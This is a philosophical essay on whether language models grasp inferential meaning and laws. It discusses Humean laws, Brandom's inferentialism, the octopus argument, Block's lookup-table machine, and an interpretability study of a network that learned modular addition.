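A machine can find laws of this sort without any idea of necessity. Callender mentions a computer program that, in 2009, produced a conservation law and Newton's second law from data about simple systems such as double pendulums. The program tried out formulas, kept the ones that gave accurate predictions and compact summaries, and modified them.

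Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, object that if laws were summaries, experiments would make no sense. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted put a compass needle parallel to a wire, ran a current through the wire and saw the needle turn. By his account, others had tried this with the needle at right angles to the wire and seen nothing. Experimenters often create arrangements that may never have existed before, and they expect a true law to apply to them. Dewar and Weatherall argue that a summary of what has happened so far gives no reason to expect this. They add that if an experimenter had made the record different, its best summary might have been different too.

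Followers of Hume reply that the record includes Ørsted's needle too, since it covers the future as well as the past. That is correct, but Ørsted has seen only a small part of the record, and the reply gives him no reason to rely on a pattern in that part. People who believe in necessary connections may not be able to give him one either, because they also face Hume's problem about the future.

Another objection is that a summary's simplicity depends on which predicates are allowed. Suppose we invent a predicate, *F*, that is true of exactly the things that actually exist and of nothing else. "Everything is *F*" is then as simple as a sentence can be and implies the whole record, yet it has no implications for a handle that might have been copper. Lewis noticed this and allowed candidate laws to use only predicates for natural properties, such as mass. So besides the record and a preference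 for short summaries, the view needs a distinction between natural and unnatural ways of classifying things, much as Goodman needed one to exclude "grue".

The summary view still keeps most of the contrast between coins and copper, but it gives up the idea that copper has any tie to conduction beyond its place in the overall pattern. If the view is right, a physicist's knowledge is also knowledge of regularities, so it is no criticism of a language model to say that it has learned only regularities. A critic would need to add that the model's regularities are like the one about the coins, or that they concern words and not metals. Both sides also agree about the handle, so we can test whether a speaker knows which changes matter without settling the dispute.

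### A cat and sixteen implications

Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom formalize the idea of a range of robustness in their book *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) explains their mathematics with an example about a cat.

The account starts with a set of claims and a list of the good implications among them. An implication has a set of premises, Γ, and a set of conclusions, Δ. It is good if accepting all the premises and rejecting all the conclusions would be incoherent. Δ can contain several conclusions or none, which is convenient for bookkeeping. If an implication with no conclusions is good, its premises are incompatible.

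Suppose we know we are talking about a cat, and consider only two claims, "It has four legs" and "It lost a leg". Each side of an implication can contain neither claim, either one, or both, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible implications. In this table, the premises are on the left and the conclusions are along the top.

| | none | four legs | lost a leg | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **none** | good | good | bad | good |
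| **four legs** | bad | good | bad | good |
| **lost a leg** | bad | bad | good | good |
| **both** | good | good | good | good |

Seven of the good implications are good because the same claim appears on both sides, and nobody can coherently accept and reject the same thing. The implication with nothing on either side is good by convention. The other three good implications contain information about cats. The first is that a cat has four legs, with no further premise. The second is that it cannot both have four legs and have lost one. The third is that nobody can coherently deny both that it has four legs and that it lost one.

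The important entry is the "bad" for the inference from "lost a leg" to "four legs". The conclusion was good with no premise, so adding this premise made it bad. This never happens in classical logic, where whatever follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

Supplying "All cats have four legs" as a missing premise of the cat inference is not enough to save the classical picture, because a cat that loses a leg would then refute the premise or stop being a cat. One could add "and it has not lost a leg", then "and it was born with four", and so on. Topos Institute argues that anyone who takes this route has to believe in a final list of premises for every good inference, including those of science, and nobody has produced such a list even for cats. The list may exist even if no one can write it down, but people who reason well about cats are not using it.

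The range of robustness of an implication is the set of all the additions that leave it good. Each addition is a pair, with some added premises and some added conclusions:

range of (Γ, Δ) = all pairs (Γ′, Δ′) such that the implication from Γ and Γ′ together to Δ and Δ′ together is good.

We compute the range of "so it has four legs" by adding each of the sixteen pairs to the implication and looking up the result in the table. The implication stays good for fourteen of them. It fails when we add the premise "lost a leg", either with no new conclusion or with "four legs" as the added conclusion. These two cases are equivalent because "four legs" is already a conclusion.

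A claim's content is then a pair of ranges, one for its role as a premise and one for its role as a conclusion. In the full contents of our two claims below, "(lost; –)" means the added premise "lost a leg" and no added conclusion.

| Role | Pairs in the range | Pairs outside it |
|---|---|---|
| **"four legs" as a premise** | 12 | (–; –), (–; lost), (four; –), (four; lost) |
| **"four legs" as a conclusion** | 14 | (lost; –), (lost; four) |
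| **"lost a leg" as a premise** | 12 | (–; –), (–; four), (lost; –), (lost; four) |
| **"lost a leg" as a conclusion** | 12 | (–; –), (–; lost), (four; –), (four; lost) |

"It lost a leg" differs in content from "It does not have four legs", although "four legs" and "lost a leg" look like opposites because the first as a premise has exactly the same range as the second as a conclusion. In Hlobil and Brandom's system, negating a claim swaps its roles as premise and conclusion. If "It lost a leg" meant only "It does not have four legs", its range as a premise would also have to match the range of "four legs" as a conclusion, but the table has 12 pairs for one and 14 for the other. Given a cat, "It does not have four legs" is out of order on its own because the default is four and the speaker has given no reason to depart from it, while "It lost a leg" is fine on its own because it provides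 the reason.

The example has no claim about birth, so it labels somebody whose cat was born with three legs "incoherent", which is too harsh. A larger vocabulary would fix this, but larger vocabularies soon become unmanageable. If we add "It is Tuesday" and treat it as irrelevant, there are 64 pairs. "So it has four legs" still holds for 58 of them, and the six exceptions all have "lost a leg" as an added premise. With *n* claims there are 4^*n* pairs, which for twenty claims is more than a trillion, too many to test a speaker on.

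The mathematics also takes the list of good implications as given. It computes a word's meaning from these implications but does not explain why they are good, so the problem about Emma and her stick remains.

### Adding premises to a prompt

An experimenter can still fill in some of the table for a language model. She puts an extra sentence in front of the prompt "Tibbles is a cat, so the number of legs Tibbles has is" and records the probability that the model gives to "four". The figures below are invented, for three imaginary models.

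| Extra sentence | Bare association | Keyword rule | Grasped inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It is Tuesday. | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Tibbles lost a leg. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Tibbles lost a collar. | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| A surgeon removed one of Tibbles's legs. | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Tibbles lost a leg, but a surgeon reattached it. | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The model with the bare association has tied "cat" to "four" and gives the same answer whatever text comes first. The model that has grasped the inference keeps its answer when the preceding text mentions Tuesday and drops it when Tibbles loses a leg. The keyword model would also pass these two tests, because it lowers the probability of "four" whenever the word "lost" appears. But a lost collar lowers that probability by 0.89, almost as much as a lost leg (0.90), and the sentence about the surgeon's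 operation has hardly any effect because it doesn't contain "lost". A good test therefore needs sentences that share words with the defeater but don't change the number of legs, and others that describe the loss of a leg in different words.

The last sentence in the table shows why the formal account uses sets of added premises instead of a list of premises that defeat the conclusion. Adding that the cat lost a leg defeats the conclusion, but also adding that an operation succeeded restores it. A list of forbidden premises couldn't capture this, because the premise about the lost leg is present in both cases.

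A model could in principle learn all of this from text. In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that training is similar to experimenting by varying one circumstance at a time to see what difference it makes. Across enough varied text, the network learns which earlier tokens affect the next one and which do not. Pietsch describes the finished model as a vast collection of probabilistic laws linking combinations of input tokens to the probabilities of output tokens, and thinks that this lets it separate necessary relationships from spurious ones.

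If Pietsch is right, prediction does not by its nature limit a model to bare associations. But some things make a difference to the next word without making a difference to a cat. People rarely write that an ordinary cat has four legs, and they do write about cats with three, so a model of the text alone could overestimate how many cats have lost a leg. Everyday writing might also contain an accidental link between Tuesdays and visits to the vet. The model should use that link to predict the text, but not to answer a question about Tibbles.

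### Laws about the program

Suppose a developer freezes the weights of the bare-association model and has it always choose the most probable token. Then the same input always gives the same output. Whenever someone types that a named animal is a cat and asks how many legs it has, the model writes "four".

This regularity is lawlike. It does not depend on which names people happen to have typed, whereas the silver in Goodman's pocket depended on which coins he happened to have there. It also supports counterfactuals. If someone had typed "Felix" yesterday, the program would have written "four" for Felix, and an engineer who knows the weights could predict this. But the program would also have written "four" if the user had said that Felix lost a leg. The regularity connects a typed sentence with a written one. It gives us no reason to think that the program treats being a cat as lawfully connected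 with having four legs, or that it treats the first as a reason for the second.

In *A Modest Proposal*, Tim Maudlin separates two senses in which a law may "support" a counterfactual. The first concerns what would in fact have happened, and the second concerns what someone who accepts the law will infer. The two are easy to confuse because both involve the words "law" and "would". A woman who accepts as a law that copper conducts will infer that the wooden handle would have conducted if it had been copper. If she thinks that the coins in a pocket are silver by accident, she will not infer that the penny would have been silver if it had been in the pocket. Laws of psychology may well explain both reactions, but they would not make her regard the coins as she regards the copper.

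Suppose we give a program two prompts. In the first, all the coins in a pocket are silver, Anna drops in a copper penny, and the program has to complete "The penny is made of". In the second, Anna replaces a wooden handle with a copper one, and the program has to say whether the new handle conducts heat. If it answers "copper" and "yes", it has applied the law that copper conducts heat without applying the accidental pattern among the coins to the penny. If it answers "silver" to the first, it has extended that pattern to a coin that doesn't fit it. With the weights fixed, a law about the program guarantees its answers either way. So we can't tell from the existence of such laws whether the program distinguishes laws from accidents, and we have to look at how its answers change from case to case.

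The fact that a system obeys laws is not evidence for or against its having reasons. If the laws of physics govern a chemist's brain, then her conclusion about copper is the lawful result of earlier states, but she may still have drawn it because the sample was copper. This undercuts the common argument that a language model cannot have reasons for what it writes because its output is the result of a fixed calculation.

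A model can treat a connection as lawlike without producing the same words every time. Developers usually let a model choose at random among several probable tokens, so even a model that handles every case in the table well would sometimes make the isolated mistake of writing "three" for a healthy cat. A model that always wrote "four", even for injured cats, would be more regular but show less understanding of cats.

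Getting the whole table right would be good evidence that a model treats the link between cats and four legs as holding in some circumstances and failing in others. It would not show that the model inferred "four" from "Tibbles is a cat". Tibbles is a traditional name for a cat in England, so the name alone might have led to the answer. An experimenter can test this by changing the first sentence to "Tibbles is a parrot" and checking whether the model still writes "four".

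## The octopus on the telegraph cable: whether text alone can teach inferential roles

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through a cable on the seabed. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at detecting patterns. After enough listening, it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in B's place.

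The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told this story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) to show that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone. The octopus copes well with small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how well it works. The octopus can only reply with the kind of vague praise that B used to send. Later a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

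Current chatbots do better than this. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea suggests that a model could at least recommend a smaller coconut, or ask what colour the bear is before saying whether to climb a tree. But good advice doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because chatbots are trained on web text that includes a lot about catapults and bears, while the cable carried nothing about either. Their argument is about what anyone could learn from such a cable.

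### What travels along the cable

The argument has six steps.

1. The octopus receives only the form of the messages, that is, which signals follow which.
2. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from access to only one side of it.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the messages mean.
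5. A language model that learns only from text is in the octopus's position.
6. So such a model cannot learn what the text means.

An inferentialist rejects step 2. If the meaning of "It is copper" lies in what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out, then meaning is a relation between sentences, and the cable carries sentences. Step 3 may still be true, but without step 2 it does not support the argument's conclusion.

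This does not yet show that the octopus will learn anything. The cable carries what A and B said, but on Brandom's view the inferential role of a sentence concerns what they ought to conclude from it. A and B make mistakes, and they leave the most obvious steps unsaid. So the inferentialist must also claim that the messages contain enough evidence for a capable learner to work out which inferences are good.

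Some philosophers reject step 3 instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano without any contact with him, because she belongs to a community that has long used his name. A model that learns from the community's text might inherit reference in the same way. By this argument, the octopus's word "bear" could refer to bears even if the octopus couldn't tell a bear from a boat. Its messages would then be about bears, but this would not enable the octopus to make any inferences about them.

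Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that those who think a system with a purely syntactic task can learn only syntax must assume that syntax is never enough for meaning. He regards this assumption as an empirical claim that may be false, and thinks it is false at least for inference. A model has to predict far more text than it can memorise, so it needs a more compact way of predicting. Learning that cars are vehicles, for example, would help it predict many sentences.

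### Maps of words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the best-known reply to the octopus argument. They rely on conceptual role semantics, a close relative of inferentialism that explains the meaning of a concept by its relations to a thinker's other concepts. Many words that everyone understands, such as "justice", have no obvious object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all. People's writing about justice also shows how they use the concept. Someone who calls a verdict unjust because the judge took a bribe shows one way she connects justice with money. With enough writing of this kind, a model could learn these connections from text alone.

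Translation offers some evidence that text carries structure of this sort. Suppose one octopus listens only to English and another only to German. Each makes a map in which words with similar uses lie close together. On the English map "dog" is near "cat" and far from "bridge", and on the German one "Hund" is near "Katze" and far from "Brücke". Søgaard cites work in which researchers aligned such maps and extracted a bilingual dictionary without using any translated text. The two maps have similar shapes, presumably because both groups of speakers talk about much the same world.

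A good map could still leave out many inferential relations. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, so they may well end up close together, but a bath that is hot all through cannot also be cold. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) questions whether similarities among vectors are enough for conceptual roles, which involve patterns of inference more like those in a theory. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a model's meanings depend on how its internal states relate to one another, and that nobody can infer these relations from its architecture. A dictionary extracted from the maps, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the network uses those relations to draw conclusions.

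Block's version of conceptual role semantics also requires more than relations among concepts. As Millière and Buckner point out, his original account placed conceptual roles between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs. The role of "red" would then include thinking "red" on seeing a ripe strawberry, and reaching for that strawberry instead of a green one. These are the entry and departure transitions that Sellars described. The octopus's only inputs and outputs are pulses in a cable.

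A woman who has been blind from birth can infer that a red scarf is coloured, that it is not green, and that a sighted friend can pick it out in daylight. Few people would say she has no concept of red. But she has touched scarves and talked to her friend face to face, so her case shows only that someone can have a concept without perceiving what it applies to. It doesn't show that a thinker could have all its concepts this way, as the octopus would have to.

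### Three grades of inferentialism

Inferentialists disagree about whether perception and action belong to the meaning of a word. Brandom distinguished three positions. Weak inferentialism holds that a claim must have inferential connections to have conceptual content, but may need other things too. Strong inferentialism holds that such connections are enough, if the links from perception to language and from language to action count as inferential. Hyper-inferentialism holds that connections among sentences alone are enough.

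*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) applies these grades to language models. It suggests that a model with access only to text may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, while a model that also takes images could fit the strong version. Brandom calls his own view strong inferentialism, so by this account the octopus falls short of his standard for "red". The paper leaves open whether any language model really uses concepts.

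*How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli 2023) argues that Brandom has misdescribed his own theory, which is hyper-inferentialist when spelled out, and that the strong version of inferentialism is circular. For example, the strong version includes a rule that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "The ball is red". This rule is supposed to help explain what "red" means, but nobody could apply it without already knowing which balls are red. The rule that "The ball is red" commits a speaker to "The ball is coloured" avoids this problem because it quotes the word "red" without using it.

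People understood "red" for thousands of years before anyone measured a wavelength of light, so describing the ball in terms of wavelengths to escape the circle would not state what they knew.

Simonelli still has to explain why "red" seems to have more to do with eyesight than "prime number" does. He points to inferences about what other people can see. We can infer "Maria sees that the ball is red" from "The ball is red", "The ball is in front of Maria" and "The lighting is good", but nothing similar holds for prime numbers. The connection with eyesight is therefore part of the meaning of "red", but it is still an inference from some sentences to another. Detective stories contain many such inferences, and a model could learn from them that a witness in a dark cellar would not have noticed the colour of a thread.

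If this answer is right, someone who learned every inference about colours in a room where everything was black or white would already have the concept of red. She might not know which was which if we showed her a red ball and a green one, but Simonelli would have to say that she lacked only a skill in applying the concept. His opponents will reply that being able to pick out red things is a large part of having the concept. In everyday life, nobody has to choose between these descriptions, because sighted people learn the skill and the inferences together.

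### Concepts without feeling

At the 2025 Zürich conference *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, Simonelli applied inferentialism to language models in a talk called "Sapience without Sentience". He argued that training on language alone is enough for a system to master inference. Inferentialists hold that a system that has mastered the inferences has the concepts, so he concluded that we should credit language models with concepts, including concepts of things they have never perceived.

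Sapience is the ability to use concepts in reasoning, and sentience is the capacity to feel or be aware of anything. Brandom's parrot is sentient but not sapient, and Simonelli describes language models as the reverse.

The inference about Maria shows why he can separate having concepts from having feelings. To conclude that Maria sees a red ball, one has to know what follows from facts about balls, people and lighting, but one does not have to see the ball or know what seeing it is like. A system could therefore make such inferences perfectly and feel nothing, so its success gives us no reason to think that it feels anything. An inferentialist defines concepts by inference, and so needs some further argument to show that a being with concepts also has feelings. A sapient being without feelings may still be hard to imagine, because all the creatures we know to have concepts also have feelings.

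The claim that training is enough for mastery is the step most open to doubt. Inferences run from sentences to sentences, so text at least contains the right kind of material for learning them. But a model that predicts text well may still miss defeaters, so an experimenter would have to test each model for mastery.

### Titus on statistics and meaning

Lisa Miracchi Titus, in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), argues that the behaviour of language models is best explained by their sensitivity to the statistics of words, such as which occur together, rather than to what the words mean. Suppose a model completes "She bought a car, so she bought a" with "vehicle". It may have responded to the fact that cars are vehicles, but people also use the two words together in characteristic ways, and the developers built the network to exploit such patterns. If the patterns alone account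 for the output, the meaning of "car" isn't needed to explain it.

The worry is serious because statistics and meaning usually lead to the same answer. The imaginary keyword model, which reacted to the word "lost", was right about Tibbles's lost leg and wrong about the lost collar.

Suppose a clerk who sorts a company's letters can recognise a complaint in any wording and notices when a later paragraph withdraws it. We could truthfully say that he responds only to patterns of ink, as we could of anyone who reads a letter. "Sensitivity to statistics" likewise describes both the keyword model and the clerk. Søgaard makes a related point, that accidental and relevant cues can each be syntactic or semantic. He suspects that Titus and others who deny that models have any semantics mean only that the models' words don't refer to the world. He thinks that to deny even inferential semantics, they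 would have to hold that the model had memorised every inference it makes.

That reading may be too generous. Titus's claim is about what explains a model's behaviour, and someone could accept that models generalise to new sentences while still explaining this by statistics. Millière and Buckner's warning against the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating a system's training objective as a full account of what it does, is more relevant. A model could predict "vehicle" by tracking which things are kinds of other things. If it does, its use of the relation between cars and vehicles is part of the statistical explanation rather than an alternative to it.

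Millière and Buckner allow, however, that facts about a model before training, including its architecture and data, can limit what it learns. The octopus argument starts from the data. If information is not in the messages, even clever prediction cannot recover it. So despite the warning, refuting Bender and Koller's argument still requires rejecting one of its six steps.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that undercut claims that a model has mental states by explaining its behaviour through other causes. It finds that these arguments weaken the case for such states without refuting it. The same seems true of Titus's argument. She gives a reason to distrust fluent output, but she would need evidence about what happens inside trained models to show that meaning plays no part.

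### The bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a stronger conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Hattiangadi had objected to Brandom that Emma's blows with the stick are consistent with many different norms. She and Schoubye start from the fact that a string of letters is consistent with many different meanings.

In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people will judge that she said something false. The others had every reason to think she meant the cricket bat, and on that interpretation the sentence was true. But her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, so their interpretation does not change what she said.

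Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word. The same sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and even in English "boot" can mean part of a car in London but only footwear in Toronto. A speaker therefore has to connect her words with one set of conventions, though she need not do so consciously. If Sita says "bat" because she is thinking of a flying mammal, that is enough for her to have the required intention.

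They then argue that language models cannot have even this much. Before a network processes a text, a program divides it into tokens, which often do not match units of meaning, and every occurrence of "bat" receives the same number, whatever the word means. The same type of network can also learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and it has no way to determine which kind of data it has received. Finally, its training consists entirely of predicting tokens. If it has any beliefs or intentions, they say, these are about tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about trains, whereas a model has only stored information about token sequences.

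Much of this describes the network before it has been trained or has processed a text. Every "bat" starts with the same vector, but attention soon makes the vectors differ. Arai and Tsugawa note that "bank" gets one representation in a text about rivers and another in a text about money. The same untrained network could have learned about proteins, but what matters is what it contains after learning English.

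The argument from training commits the redescription fallacy. A network can acquire a state because it improves predictions without that state being about predictions, so the model may have stored something about trains. Anotherpanacea adds that one could make a similar argument about the brain, since no single step in the firing of neurons contains an intention, yet people have intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could fall back on the stronger argument that, even if the network has separate states for the two kinds of bat, those states are only lists of numbers, which can also have many interpretations. But they would then have to explain what gives Sita's concepts their content. An inferentialist will say that their role in her reasoning does, and will ask why a model's states could not have such a role.

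### An electrical panel that obeys the rules for "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a role has no meaning unless the things that fill it already do. They take the easiest case for their opponents, the word "and". Suppose a model always follows the standard rules, going from "A" and "B" to "A and B", and from "A and B" to either part. They argue that "and" in its output is still meaningless, because the rules are only templates. An AND gate, an electrical component whose output is high only when both inputs are high, has the same structure, and nobody thinks its output is about anything.

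The gate illustrates their point even better than they say, because its behaviour does not even determine which logical word it resembles.

| First input | Second input | Output | With high as "true" | With low as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true: true | false, false: false |
| high | low | low | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| low | high | low | false, true: false | true, false: true |
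| low | low | low | false, false: false | true, true: true |

The same gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true" and "or" if low voltage does, and nothing in the wiring favours either reading.

However, the two words differ once someone uses the output as a premise. One may infer "It is cold" from "It is cold and it is wet", but not from "It is cold or it is wet". A system that makes only the first inference settles which word applies, while the gate leaves this open because it does not use its output as a premise for anything.

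A sentence such as "It is wet" also has connections that a two-input panel cannot copy. It follows from "It is soaked" and rules out "It is bone dry". Søgaard credits a system with inferential semantics only if its network of relations covers a sizeable share of everyday concepts. He uses this condition to deny that a water clock understands time, and the AND gate fails it too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye will say that a larger template is still a template. An inferentialist denies this, since on that view sentences get their content from the whole network of inferences and have none before they enter it. The AND gate argument therefore does not refute the inferentialist, because it assumes that content has to come before inference. But the inferentialist still has to say what makes a pattern of transitions a pattern of inferences. Brandom's answer involves speakers who hold each other to their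 claims, and a wiring diagram cannot show whether anyone does that.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from them and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model is not sensitive to meaning. A hyper-inferentialist will ask how the meanings could differ if speakers of English* accept all the same inferences. A strong inferentialist can allow that they differ, since these speakers might say "red" when they look at grass. But many of their other words would then need different meanings too, because the texts that call grass green also mention that cows eat it.

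### A camera on the island

Many current models learn from images as well as text and can operate other programs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a paper on whether a model's vectors connect with the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière note how far models have moved in this direction since they first circulated the work in April 2023. Step 5 of the octopus argument is false of these models, which are like an octopus that has a camera and a mechanical arm on A's island.

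Arai and Tsugawa expect that a text-only model would come to believe apples are rainbow-coloured if someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout its training text. Such a model learns about apples only through the people who write its text and rate its answers. A model with a camera can also learn by looking at an apple, and what it sees can conflict with what people have told it.

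Tools can have a similar effect. A model working from memory may cite a court case that never took place, because it has learned what citations look like. If it can search a database of cases, the search will find nothing and the model can correct itself. Anotherpanacea connects this with Sellars's idea of picturing, a relation in which utterances, considered as events in the world, reliably map the objects around them. On this view, a model can be part of a system that pictures the world only if it is connected to the world, for example through a camera or a laboratory instrument.

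Even if a model has a camera, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can point out that a picture also reaches the network as numbers. Seeing red things is not enough for having the concept of red, since the parrot sees them without having it. What the model sees has to affect what it infers. If it calls a strawberry ripe because it looks red in a photograph, it should reconsider on learning that the photographer used a red lamp.

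Strong inferentialists and hyper-inferentialists still disagree about some of these models. A man who loses his sight at forty keeps his concept of red. Suppose, similarly, that developers disconnect the camera from a model that learned with one, and it then answers every typed question about red things exactly as a text-only model does. A hyper-inferentialist has to treat the two models alike. A strong inferentialist can say that only the model that learned with a camera has the concept, because it could still tell a red apple from a green one if someone plugged the camera back in.

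## A table of stored answers and a network that learned a rule

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation about anything. A huge team of programmers first writes down every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. They might model that side on Block's Aunt Bertha. When a visitor types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the visitor replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

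If a visitor says that a sample is copper, the machine can reply that it conducts electricity. If the visitor adds that the sample is a loose powder whose grains are all coated in oxide, the machine withdraws the claim, because the programmers anticipated that conversation as well. It would pass any robustness test that lasts an hour or less. Block concludes that it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other.

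Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 conversations. But the machine only has to be conceivable to refute the definition Block is attacking, which equates intelligence with the ability to reply sensibly to anything. He accepts that Martians whose minds process information quite differently from ours could be intelligent, as long as they aren't looking up their replies.

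*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. It is hard to see how an hour's transcript could show a lack of intelligence, because Block stipulates that every remark in it is sensible.

Language models are not tables of stored conversations. Millière and Buckner point out that they write text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model could still store a great many small associations. Millière and Buckner also describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks that models do well mainly on cases close to their training examples.

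### One cause for many answers

Suppose two machines both output "It conducts" when given the name of any of fifty metals. The first has a separate link from each name to "conducts". The second links each name to "metal" and has a single link from "metal" to "conducts". If an engineer cuts one link to "conducts", the first machine loses one answer and the second loses all fifty.

The philosopher Martin Davies, drawing on Gareth Evans, turned this difference into a condition he called causal systematicity. Budding (2025) quotes his definition in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. A process is causally systematic, relative to some pattern, if "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" produces all the steps that fit the pattern. By this condition, someone who has a rule for metals should reach "conducts" from both "copper" and "zinc" through the same inner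 cause.

Davies used the condition to define tacit knowledge of a rule, which requires more than behaving in line with the rule but doesn't require having it written down somewhere and looking it up. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both the rule "pointy ears, so cat" and the rule "slitted pupils, so cat". We could test which rule the answers fit by showing the network a picture of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils, but we would have to intervene inside the network to learn whether the answers have a common cause.

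Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. For one mechanism to handle every sentence about coffee, those sentences must share a property it can respond to. A traditional program uses the same symbol for "coffee" everywhere, whereas a network's pattern of activity for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar. Language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, which can let the same mechanism handle them. As evidence, she cites an experiment in which researchers changed where a model located the Eiffel Tower, and its answers to differently worded questions about the location mostly changed too.

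This is some evidence of a common cause, but for a narrow pattern. The answers to differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is may share a cause even if "copper, so it conducts" and "zinc, so it conducts" do not. Budding is cautious about the evidence. The edits sometimes failed to change the answer to a paraphrased question, or changed an unrelated answer. Other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the common cause may not be where the first team located it. Budding also accepts that a speaker can tacitly know a rule of grammar without having the concepts to state it, so even a clear case of tacit knowledge would not show which concepts a model has.

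### Sums on a dial with 113 marks

In a small enough network, researchers can look for a common cause much more thoroughly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is one full turn plus 17, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing.

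The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as a table of stored answers would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

By then, the network was adding by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks and a pointer that starts at zero. At frequency 14, each number moves the pointer 14 marks for every unit, so 70 moves it 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks. The network represents the pointer's position by the cosine and sine of its angle. If the two numbers have angles *A* and *B*, it finds the cosine for their total from

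cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*,

and uses a similar formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is the cosine of the angle between the position of *c* and the position of the total. The score is 1 if they coincide and less if they do not. The network used five frequencies, so for numbers *a* and *b* the full score is roughly

score(*c*) = the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

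We can work through 70 + 60 by hand. At frequency 14, 70 puts the pointer at mark 76 and 60 puts it at mark 49. The cosines are −0.468 and −0.914, and the sines are −0.884 and 0.405. The formula gives

(−0.468 × −0.914) − (−0.884 × 0.405) = 0.786,

which is the cosine for mark 12. This is correct, because 76 + 49 = 125, or one turn and 12 marks. The number 17 also puts the pointer at mark 12, so it scores 1. But 25 puts it at mark 11 and scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The other frequencies separate them.

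| Frequency | Mark for 70 | Mark for 60 | Mark for total | Mark for 17 | Score for 17 | Mark for 25 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 76 | 49 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 11 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 77 | 66 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 84 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 45 | 87 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 8 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 2 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 1 | 33 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 24 | 69 | 93 | 93 | 1 | 57 | −0.418 |
| **Sum** | | | | | **5** | | **1.395** |

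Because 113 is prime, no two of the 113 numbers share a mark at any of these frequencies, so only the right answer can score 5. The real network weights some frequencies more than others, but 17 still gets the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing or replacing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. Replacing 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas did not change its accuracy. When they removed the ten components that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than random guessing. So the same few parts produce the answers to all the sums, including those the network had not seen in training, which is the kind of common cause Davies asked for.

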